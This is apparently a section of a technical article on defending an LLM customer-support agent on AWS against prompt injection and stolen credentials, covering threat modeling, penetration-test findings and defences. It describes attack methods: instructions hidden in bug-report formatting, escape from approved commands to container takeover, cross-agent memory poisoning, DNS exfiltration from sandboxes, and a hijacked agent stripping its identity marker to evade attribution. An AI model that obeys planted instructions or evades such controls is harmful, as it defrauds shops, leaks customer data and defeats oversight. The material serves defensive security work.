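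### Diagrams that go out of date

A threat model describes the system as it was when the model was made. If the shop adds functions for delivery dates, stock and reviews, the table gains 18 process entries. Some existing entries also need revision, because text from reviews could now influence the email function.

Cloud teams can partly solve this by generating the diagram from configuration files. Many companies write these files in Terraform and deploy their cloud resources from them. SANS, which trains security staff, has added a course exercise in which students give Terraform files to an AI agent and ask it for a STRIDE threat model and a diagram. A team could do the same each time its files change.

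This wouldn't capture everything in an agent. For an outside MCP server, the configuration file contains only the address, not the tools and descriptions, which the server's owner can change. The file also shows that a store for conversation memory exists, but not what customers have put there. To find changes to the tools, the team would need to take the tool list from the running gateway and compare it with the list it last reviewed.

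### Can a language model do the work?

The case for automating threat modeling is strong if a threat model takes days to make and goes out of date in weeks. *ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could write threat models for 100 AWS deployments. Engineers worked with AI agents to design each system, deployed its code in a test environment and wrote a reference threat model. The designs used 146 AWS services, and some contained deliberate flaws, such as open storage buckets or missing logs.

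The researchers gave six models the code that defines each system, either alone or with code for its architecture diagram. The models worked both without examples and with three sample threat models. The main measure was recall, the share of threats in the reference that the model also found:

recall = threats found / (threats found + threats missed)

The best result on each measure came from GPT-4.1 when it had both the diagram code and the examples.

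| What the model had to identify | Best recall |
|---|---|
| STRIDE threats | 98.7% |
| Threats in OWASP's general Top 10 | 90.0% |
| AWS services involved | 56.0% |
| MITRE ATT&CK techniques | 49.9% |
| Types of software weakness | 39.1% |

The results get worse as the answers become more specific. STRIDE has six categories, and most sizeable systems face threats in all of them. If the test checked mainly for matching categories, as the description suggests, a program that printed all six every time would have scored 100%. The lower figures for more specific answers are more useful to a team, which needs to know which service is affected and what its weakness is before it can fix anything.

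Recall also doesn't measure false alarms. A model that listed 200 threats, 20 of them real, could score as well as one that listed only those 20. AWS has warned that security tools with too many false alarms don't save time, because engineers have to investigate each one and begin to distrust the rest. It has released a benchmark of 14,822 code samples that tests whether models can distinguish real vulnerabilities from code that looks risky but is safe. That benchmark covers code, though, so threat models would need a similar test.

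Giving the models examples didn't always improve the results. With the diagram code, examples raised GPT-4o's recall of STRIDE threats from 66.3% to 84.2%, but they lowered the recall of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, from 57.6% to 19.6%. Adding the diagram code usually helped a little. For GPT-4.1 without examples, it raised the recall of AWS services from 44.7% to 51.3%, probably because the diagram shows connections that are hard to find in the deployment code.

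The study fits the support agent only loosely. About seven of the deployments (7.53%) were serverless. The descriptions were also snapshots, so the test doesn't cover systems that change. The reference answers came from engineers, so a model would have received no credit for finding a real threat they had missed. All six models are now old, and current ones may do considerably better.

Low cost is the best argument for using the models anyway. Munshi and colleagues put more than 2,500 hours of expert work into the dataset, about 25 hours per deployment, while all the model runs cost around $500. The runs covered six models, 100 deployments, four kinds of prompt and three repetitions, so each threat model cost roughly seven cents. The shop could run one after every change and have a person check what was new. Replacing the human review with the model's list would be risky, because a list with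 nearly perfect STRIDE coverage looks complete even if it has missed half of the specific techniques.

### What penetration tests found

A threat model records the controls a team believes in, but someone has to attack the system to find out whether they work. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat et al., 2026) describes two such tests that IBM researchers carried out on commercial agents in 2025. The agents ran in containers, not on serverless functions, but most of the failures could occur in either.

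One product was an assistant that found and fixed bugs in code on GitHub. When a developer tagged a bug report, the assistant read it, examined a copy of the code and proposed a fix. The testers began with two possible attackers, a contributor who could view the code and open bug reports, and an owner who could also edit the code. For each attacker, they listed targets and goals, such as inserting a flaw into someone else's project, stealing private code or running commands on the computers that hosted the assistant. This list is much shorter than a STRIDE table, and because it starts from an attacker's goal, it leads naturally to chains of steps.

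A contributor's access was enough to compromise the system. When a bug report contradicted the code, the assistant often relied on the report, so an attacker could invent an error and steer the proposed repair. The testers could also hide instructions in a report's formatting, where the assistant would read them but a person looking at the page would not. The assistant had a tool that ran only approved commands, but some of those commands could start others. The testers used these to take control of the container, from which they could reach cloud storage containing copies of other customers' code repositories.

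The other product let users design and publish their own agents. The testers asked whether the platform gave users more access than it should, and did not consider whether a user might build a malicious agent on purpose. Two features, a Python interpreter and a builder for custom tools, let users run system commands. The tool builder's debugging screen ran code without involving the language model, so the model's safety training made no difference. The containers held security certificates and details of internal services, and some data from earlier sessions remained in later ones.

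Afterwards, the researchers asked the development teams what protections they had relied on. The GitHub team took a developer's tagging of a report as consent to everything the assistant then did. It had also checked commands against lists of allowed and forbidden patterns. The hosting environment had served ordinary applications, so the developers assumed it was safe for an agent and its monitoring would detect an attack. The monitoring raised no alarm because the malicious actions came from a trusted internal service.

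Each of these protections would have gone in the controls column of a STRIDE table. The control for tampering with the bug report would have been "a developer reviews it", and the control for the command tool would have been "only approved commands". A second reviewer would have had little reason to object. The threat model could therefore have been complete while the product was still open to attack.

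Eykholt and colleagues chose only two products, both from IBM's own testing work, so the results can't show how common such failures are. The testers also had the source code and a diagram of the GitHub assistant, although they believe a determined attacker could have worked out the same information from outside.

A review of OpenClaw in February 2026 suggests that adding more controls creates new problems. OpenClaw has rules about who may contact the agent and which tools it may use. These rules can apply to the whole system, an agent, a session or a single tool, and the order of precedence among them is complicated. A user can write a valid rule that doesn't do what they intended, and an automatic audit won't flag it because the audit has no access to the user's intention.

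In the support agent's table, the rule that a human must approve refunds above 50 euros has a similar weak point. To test it, the shop could hide an instruction in an email's formatting, let the agent request the refund, and see whether the approver could notice the hidden instruction.

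## Which defences work, and can an attack be seen in the logs?

The shop can't stop its model from occasionally following a planted instruction, so most of its defences limit what the agent can do. Removing permissions that the agent never uses causes the least disruption, but other defences remove abilities that customers would miss.

### Narrow roles

A narrow role limits what a thief can do with stolen credentials. A developer writing such a role by hand has to read the function's code and work out every cloud call it might make. *ALPS* (Shin, Kim and Lee, 2026) automates this for functions on AWS, Google Cloud and Azure.

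ALPS reads a function's source code without running it. It uses CodeQL, a tool for searching a program's structure, to find each call to a cloud service and trace the source of its values. A set of rules then translates the call into a permission. If the code saves a file to a bucket named in an environment variable, ALPS finds the bucket's name and writes a policy that allows saving files only to that bucket. It follows every branch of the program, so a call that rarely runs still gets its permission.

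The researchers ran ALPS on 8,322 real functions and report that it produced a policy at its finest level of detail for 94.8% of them. Their table supports 96%, because the successes in its columns add up to 7,991, not the stated 7,891. This test is much larger and better documented than the one behind Pathade and colleagues' Serverless AI Shield, which also writes roles from code. But these percentages only measure how often ALPS produced a policy, and the researchers don't report how many functions still worked under the new policies. They did show that one policy blocked an attack in which a function used a wildcard permission to call another function and write to its database.

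Most of the failures involved functions that choose a resource while running, for instance from a user's input, or that make calls for which the provider requires a wildcard. The support agent's orchestrator may well belong to the first group. If it takes the name of the function to call from the model's reply, a program that analyses its code cannot determine which function that will be and can only suggest permission to call them all. The developers would have to list the five names themselves.

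ALPS also has a language model rewrite each function so that it checks every cloud call against a list of allowed calls before making it. This check still works if somebody later gives the role more permissions. It added an average of 3.9 milliseconds on AWS, 5.5 on Google Cloud and 7.2 on Azure, and raised running costs by 5.5%, 4.1% and 7.0% respectively. However, the check doesn't stop a thief who copies the credentials to a laptop and makes calls from there, so only the role's permissions limit what they can do.

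Narrow roles would have stopped one AgentCore agent from reading another's memory, but they would not prevent the teapot refund, which uses only permissions that the shop has to grant.

### Rules outside the model

A gateway can block a call before the function starts. The orchestrator sends the gateway the tool name and arguments from the model's reply. The gateway checks these, and any information it has about the caller, against a written policy, then passes the call on or returns an error. Text in the model's input can influence which call the model requests but can't change the policy.

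AgentCore has had such a feature since AWS announced it in December 2025, according to VentureBeat's *AWS goes beyond prompt level safety with automated reasoning in AgentCore*. Developers write the rules in Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives the example of an insurance company. One rule lets every logged-in user call any tool, and a second bars policyholders from calling the tool that summarises everyone's claims. As with role permissions, the gateway denies any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that permits it.

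The shop could forbid refunds above 50 euros in the same way. It could also offer different tools in different conversations, since a gateway can filter tools by the user's identity and channel, according to HKU SPACE's *Apply fine-grained access control with Bedrock AgentCore Gateway interceptors*. A conversation that starts with an unverified email doesn't need the order or refund tool. Withholding both would stop a stranger from obtaining order details or refunds by email, however persuasive the message, but real customers who email would have to log in to the chat to get either.

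This protection depends on details that are easy to miss. AgentCore runs a gateway even if nobody has attached a policy engine, the component that evaluates the rules. To find such gateways, administrators following Trend Micro's *Configure policy engine for AgentCore Gateway* open each gateway and repeat the search in every region. If a team writes the insurance company's first rule but forgets the second, the policy engine lets every user call everything. The team must also remove the orchestrator role's old permission to call the functions directly, or an attacker who steals that role can bypass the gateway.

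AWS limits the combined description of all tools under one policy engine to 400 KB, which large companies may exceed. A company with 2,000 tools would have an average of 200 bytes for each tool's names and argument types, so it would need several engines. The limit doesn't affect the shop, which has only five tools.

Policies can use scores from a content filter as well as fixed rules. *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, an article from Classmethod, shows a gateway that sends the request to AWS's content filters, which return scores between 0 and 1, and blocks the call if a score crosses a threshold. This may catch some planted instructions that no one has written a rule for, but it is only as reliable as the filter, and an attacker can reword a message until it scores below the threshold.

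Maloyan and Namiot provide the closest available measurement of how strict rules affect task completion. In their tests on older models, blocking data flows between servers stopped most attacks but also cut completed tasks by about a third. A shop with five tools and predictable requests should lose fewer tasks, because its developers can write rules for the few tool combinations it needs.

### What a proof about a policy guarantees

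On 1 December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that checks an agent's rules before a gateway enforces them. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a language model first drafts the rules from material the team selects, such as procedures, security standards and records of earlier tool calls. Greenlight then uses automated reasoning, which works out mathematically what follows from a set of rules and assumptions, to look for conflicting rules and for paths to resources the agent shouldn't reach. Before accepting a change, the team can see which recorded calls the change would have blocked. Greenlight installs the approved policy in an AgentCore gateway or in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents, where the agent can't edit it.

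CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) quotes the analyst Frank Dickson, who points out that enforcing rules outside the agent isn't new. AgentCore's existing policy feature does it, and so does a toolkit that Microsoft released in April. In Dickson's view, Greenlight's contribution is to examine every order in which an agent could call its tools and to let rules depend on what has already happened in a task. It can therefore find permissions that are dangerous only in combination, such as those behind the shop's order and email tools.

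A successful proof establishes a statement of this form:

for every sequence of calls *s*: if the policy allows *s*, then *s* meets the requirement

The requirement is a rule the team has written down, such as "no email goes to an address that isn't on the customer's account". A proof covers every scenario that the mathematical description of the system includes, whereas a test covers only one. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) wrongly explains proof as showing that a rule holds in one scenario and so "can be trusted in any situation at all".

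The proof covers only what the description includes, and Dickson says AWS's documentation is candid about this. The analysis assumes that tools report truthfully what they did, so it wouldn't catch an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule about one spelling of a value doesn't apply to another, so a shop that forbids refunds on orders marked "cancelled" would also have to cover "canceled". The permissions check covers only the runtimes and gateways that the customer names, and doesn't establish that the agent can't reach a different gateway. The solver can't reach an answer for some questions.

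The requirement can also be wrong. Suppose the shop requires that its agent never refund more than 50 euros without approval and never refund somebody else's order. Greenlight could prove that the policy ensures both, and the teapot customer would still get 45 euros for their own order, because no written rule forbids that refund. Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026) promise "full coverage" from this kind of verification in *Prove It, Part 2*, an article on AWS's site for startups, but the verification covers only the written rules.

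The shop could add one that allows a refund only after the order record shows a return. The proof would then be useful against the teapot attack, provided that warehouse staff enter the returns and customers can't. Honest customers with broken mugs would also have to wait for their refunds until the pieces arrive.

Much of the effort goes into agreeing on such rules. Shashi Bellamkonda of Info-Tech, another analyst in the same article, notes that security, legal and finance teams all have a say. Bellamkonda adds that finance can set a refund limit, but a person still has to interpret an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers.

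### Checks inside the functions

The refund function can enforce some rules better than a gateway can, because it has access to the shop's records. A limit of 50 euros per call doesn't stop the model from issuing two refunds of 45 euros. A rule that also counts earlier calls in the same task might catch the second refund, but not if the customer starts a new conversation first. The function can add up all earlier refunds on the order and reject any new one that would bring the total above what the customer paid.

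The email function needs an even simpler change. It should take a customer number from the orchestrator instead of an address from the model, and look up the address itself, so that a hijacked model can't send anyone's order to a stranger. The orchestrator has to fill in the customer number from the login, because a hijacked model could supply the wrong one.

Such checks also apply when an attacker has stolen the orchestrator's role and calls the functions without going through the gateway. They fail against someone who steals the refund function's own role, because that person can use the payment key directly. Their main drawback is inflexibility. For example, an agent that can email only the address on the account can't help a customer who has lost access to that mailbox.

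### Limits on outgoing traffic

An attacker who has made the agent read a secret still has to send it out of the system. The order and document functions don't need internet access, so the developers can remove it without affecting customers. The web-page function is harder to restrict because it does need access. Limiting it to a list of sites, such as those of the couriers, would stop the attack from AgentCorruption in which a poisoned memory made agents fetch new instructions from the attacker's page. Greenlight, by default, denies every network destination that the team hasn't approved.

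The list should cover DNS lookups as well as connections, because Unit 42 and BeyondTrust both got data out of AWS's sandbox through DNS. Even a complete list doesn't stop data from leaving by an approved route, such as an email or the chat reply. The shop's agent would also no longer be able to view photographs on a customer's own page, so the shop would need an upload form.

Requiring a token for the metadata service is a narrower defence. It keeps credentials from simple web tools but not from shell tools, so it does little to protect coding agents. It takes almost no work, apart from updating old software that relies on version 1. Owners of agents deployed before AWS's change in February 2026 should check which version their agents use.

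### Separate accounts

Mitigant describes the permissions in AgentCore's old default role as "account-wide", which suggests that separating agents by AWS account is a coarse but effective defence. If the support agent has its own account, a wildcard over every memory store covers only that agent's stores. An overly broad role there gives no access to the finance team's agents in another account unless someone has also granted access from that account.

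Account separation therefore protects against undiscovered mistakes, which a narrow role can't do if the mistake is in the role itself. It doesn't protect anything inside the support account, and the orders database and payment key must be in that account or reachable from it. The shop also has to manage another set of users, bills and logs. That is probably too much work for a company with one agent, but a company with a public chatbot and an internal agent that approves payments has a strong reason to use separate accounts.

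### One agent to read, another to act

The defences described so far let hostile text reach the model and limit its effects. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called AgentSandbox, which keeps most of that text away from the persistent agent that holds the user's details. This agent never deals with outside services. AgentSandbox starts a temporary agent to deal with them for each task.

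A filter gives the temporary agent only the personal data that the task needs. Fixed rules check everything that passes between the temporary agent and the outside world, and another filter cleans its result before the persistent agent reads it. If a web page hijacks the temporary agent, the attacker gets little data and loses control when the task ends, because the agent ends with it. The paper reports that the design kept agents useful while substantially reducing the risk to privacy, but it presents AgentSandbox as a conceptual framework, so its results are weak evidence of how a shop's version would perform.

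In the shop, a reading agent could fetch a page that supposedly shows the broken mug and answer a few fixed yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture shows a mug and whether the mug is broken. The acting agent would receive only the answers, so a false refund policy hidden on the page couldn't reach it. If the reading agent wrote a free-form summary instead, the summary could include the false policy.

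The separation doesn't stop false evidence that fits the fixed questions. For example, a photograph of somebody else's broken mug also produces "yes" and "yes". AgentSandbox also assumes that the user's own requests are harmless. That is reasonable for a personal assistant, whose owner has no motive to attack it, but not for the shop's support agent, whose users include people with a motive, such as the person with the teapot. The separation also requires at least one extra model call for each page and loses any detail that the fixed questions leave out.

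### Human approval

*AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that most organisations have a person check each step an agent takes. In the article, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argues that small errors add up. He says an agent with an error rate of 0.1% per step gets through 1,000 steps without a mistake about 35% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is nearer 37%). The support agent makes four model calls per message, so at the same rate it would handle 99.6% of messages without an error. At 5,000 messages a day, about 20 would contain an error.

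Human checks do have the weakness Garman describes, although he is selling an alternative to them. Bellamkonda observes that people who approve every action start to miss things, and in Maloyan and Namiot's tests approval only halved the cross-server attacks. EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls* (2026) reports that AWS staff still approve security measures that could be intrusive, and that Amazon's chief security officer, Steve Schmidt, wants reviewers to ask how they can prove an AI's conclusion.

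Human approval works better when employees have fewer requests to check. Suppose one message in 25 ends in a refund, which makes 200 refunds a day. At two minutes each, checking them all takes nearly seven hours. If a tenth of them exceed 50 euros, checking only those takes 40 minutes, and the employee may still read the last one carefully. No employee would check the teapot customer's request for 45 euros. A fraudster who learns the limit will stay below it, so the shop should also send a random sample of small refunds for review.

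The approval page should show the employee the order record, the return status and the customer's actual words, all taken from the database instead of the model. These are safer evidence than the model's explanation, which may repeat the attacker's claim in better prose.

### The four routes, counted again

The support agent began with four routes from a tool's result to a harmful action. The chat and incoming email reach the model directly, and each can lead to a refund or an outgoing email, which adds four more routes. In the table, the changes are applied one after another.

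| Change | Routes from tool results | Direct routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Narrow roles and a separate account | 4 | 4 |
| The order function returns only status, items and amounts | 2 | 4 |
| A reading agent turns web pages into fixed answers | 0 | 4 |
| The gateway withholds refunds from conversations that start by email | 0 | 3 |
| The email function sends fixed messages to the address on the account | 0 | 1 |

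Narrow roles are still useful despite the result in the second row, because they protect against stolen credentials, which this table doesn't count. Leaving out the delivery note, as in the third row, gives the most protection for the effort. The model rarely needs the note to answer a question, and the change takes a few lines of code. The developers also have to leave out other text that customers write, such as gift messages and the recipient's name.

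In the last row, fixing only the recipient would stop leaks but not abuse, because a hijacked model could still send a customer a convincing message from the shop's real address with a link to a fake login page. Fixing the wording as well prevents this, but a person then has to handle unusual requests.

The only remaining attack is lying in the chat to get a refund, a kind of fraud that shops faced long before LLM agents. The refund function can require a recorded return, with an exception for cheap items, such as one refund of up to 20 euros per customer per year. The teapot costs more than that, so a refund for it would still require a return. Under this limit, a hundred dishonest customers could take at most 2,000 euros a year. They could get around the limit by opening new accounts, but each refund would still need a paid order.

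These counts show which routes exist, but they don't measure how often anyone would succeed. They also hold only if nobody changes the configuration. An employee can't restore the old email tool by rewriting the orchestrator's prompt, but a developer could add it back for convenience.

### Why the agent's calls look normal

When the broken-mug customer gets a refund, the logs show an order lookup followed by a refund. The teapot customer's conversation produces the same two calls, from the same role and with arguments of the same form, so an alarm that looks for unusual calls would not flag it.

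The shop can look for unusual results instead, such as refunds without returns, or refunds in conversations where the customer never asked for one. The second test would catch the teapot case, but successful attacks are rare enough that most alarms will be false. With GPT-6 Sol and 50 serious injection attempts a day, 1.4 would succeed on average. If all the successful attacks aimed at refunds, and a detector caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of other refunds, it would raise about 11 alarms a day, of which one or two would be real. A shop this size could check that many, but at a hundred times the volume it would need dedicated staff.

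An attacker using stolen credentials doesn't go through the model, so their actions don't appear in the agent's record of its reasoning and tool calls. They appear in the cloud provider's logs, if the customer has turned the right ones on.

### What Mitigant found in the logs

In June 2026, Mitigant replayed the attacks that Unit 42's findings on AgentCore made possible and examined the traces each one left. It set up two agents in one account, gave the first the toolkit's wildcard role, and had it use all four wildcard permissions to attack the second. The exercise took about four minutes, most of it spent creating the agents, and the attack itself took under a minute.

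CloudTrail, AWS's log of calls, records AgentCore's management events by default. These are calls that concern the resources themselves, such as listing the agents in an account. It records data events, which are calls that use those resources, such as reading a conversation, only if the customer enables this.

| What the attacker did | Recorded by default | Recorded with data events on |
|---|---|---|
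| Listed the memories and agents | yes | yes |
| Downloaded the other agent's image | yes | yes |
| Read its memory | no | the call, without the conversation |
| Planted a false memory | no | the call, without the text |
| Started a code interpreter session | no | the call, without the contents |
| Sent the other agent instructions | no | the call, without the instructions |

With the default settings, an investigator would see someone explore the environment and download an image, but none of the harmful actions. CloudTrail also treats calls to ordinary Lambda functions as data events, so the investigator would miss a direct call to the refund function unless the function wrote its own log.

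Turning on data events is of limited help. Mitigant found that the attack made up only a small fraction of the recorded events, because agents read their memories all the time. AWS also replaces the contents of requests with a note that it has hidden them for security reasons, so the log can show that one agent wrote to another's memory but not what it wrote. Hiding the contents is reasonable, since the conversations contain personal details and many people may have access to the logs, but it means the victim of a poisoned memory has to search the store by hand.

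The shop can address this by having the orchestrator log every memory it saves, with an identifier and the text's source. A scheduled job can then compare the store with that log. An entry that the orchestrator never logged came from somewhere else, so an employee can delete it without judging whether it sounds suspicious. The orchestrator must be able to add to the log but not alter what is already there, or a thief with its role could insert the missing lines afterwards. The comparison still wouldn't flag a lie that a customer told in the chat and the orchestrator saved in the normal way.

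Mitigant sells the platform it used for the replay, which also drafts detection rules from the recorded events, but any AWS customer can easily check its observations about the logs. It puts prevention first, by removing wildcards and keeping memory identifiers out of images. The speed of its attack supports this priority. Schmidt told EconoTimes that, in a different attack, one of AWS's sensors activated 87 seconds after the attacker began operating. That is fast by the usual standards, but Mitigant's attack took less time than that.

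### Who was behind a call?

Each step of a refund uses a different identity. The customer logs in to the chat, the orchestrator calls the gateway under its own role, the gateway calls the function under another role, and the function uses the payment key. Each step records only the identity just before it, so the payment service records only the shop. HKU SPACE's *Govern AI agent tool access with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* lists this among five common failures in company systems that use MCP, describing it as the inability to answer "who invoked what, when".

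AWS has been adding identities to its logs. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports a preview feature that gives each agent its own identity, so two agents can appear separately in the logs. In November, AWS began recording two identities in its service for agents that operate office programs on a virtual desktop. The agent works with a particular employee's permissions, and the records name both the agent and the employee (최, 2026, *'누구 대신 일했나' 남긴다⋯AWS, 기업용 AI 에이전트에 업무 과정 기록 기능 도입*). The service also saves an image of the screen before each action.

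Another new feature, trusted identity propagation, can copy details from a person's login token into CloudTrail. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) uses it to tell an engineer's own actions from those of a coding agent on the engineer's laptop. The method relies on agents identifying themselves, which the common ones do by setting an environment variable with a session number. Steele reasons that agents generally aren't malicious and don't try to hide. But a hijacked agent that can run commands might remove the variable before acting, and its actions would then appear under the engineer's name.

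All of this suits employees better than customers, because an employee has an account in the company's directory, while a person who emails the shop has only an address that anyone can forge. For chat customers, the shop can build a simpler version in which the orchestrator gives each conversation a number and adds it to every tool call, and each function logs it. The orchestrator has to add the number itself, because a planted instruction could make the model supply a different one.

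An investigator can use the number to trace a refund to a customer, but not to find the reason for the refund. If the attack came through a web page, the trace would lead to an honest customer who had only asked the agent to look at the page. To find the page, the investigator needs the model's saved input. Saving the input to the last model call of each conversation is enough, because it contains all the earlier results. At about 5,000 tokens, or 20 KB, per conversation, the shop would store about 100 MB a day. The storage is cheap, but the files need as much protection as the conversation memory.
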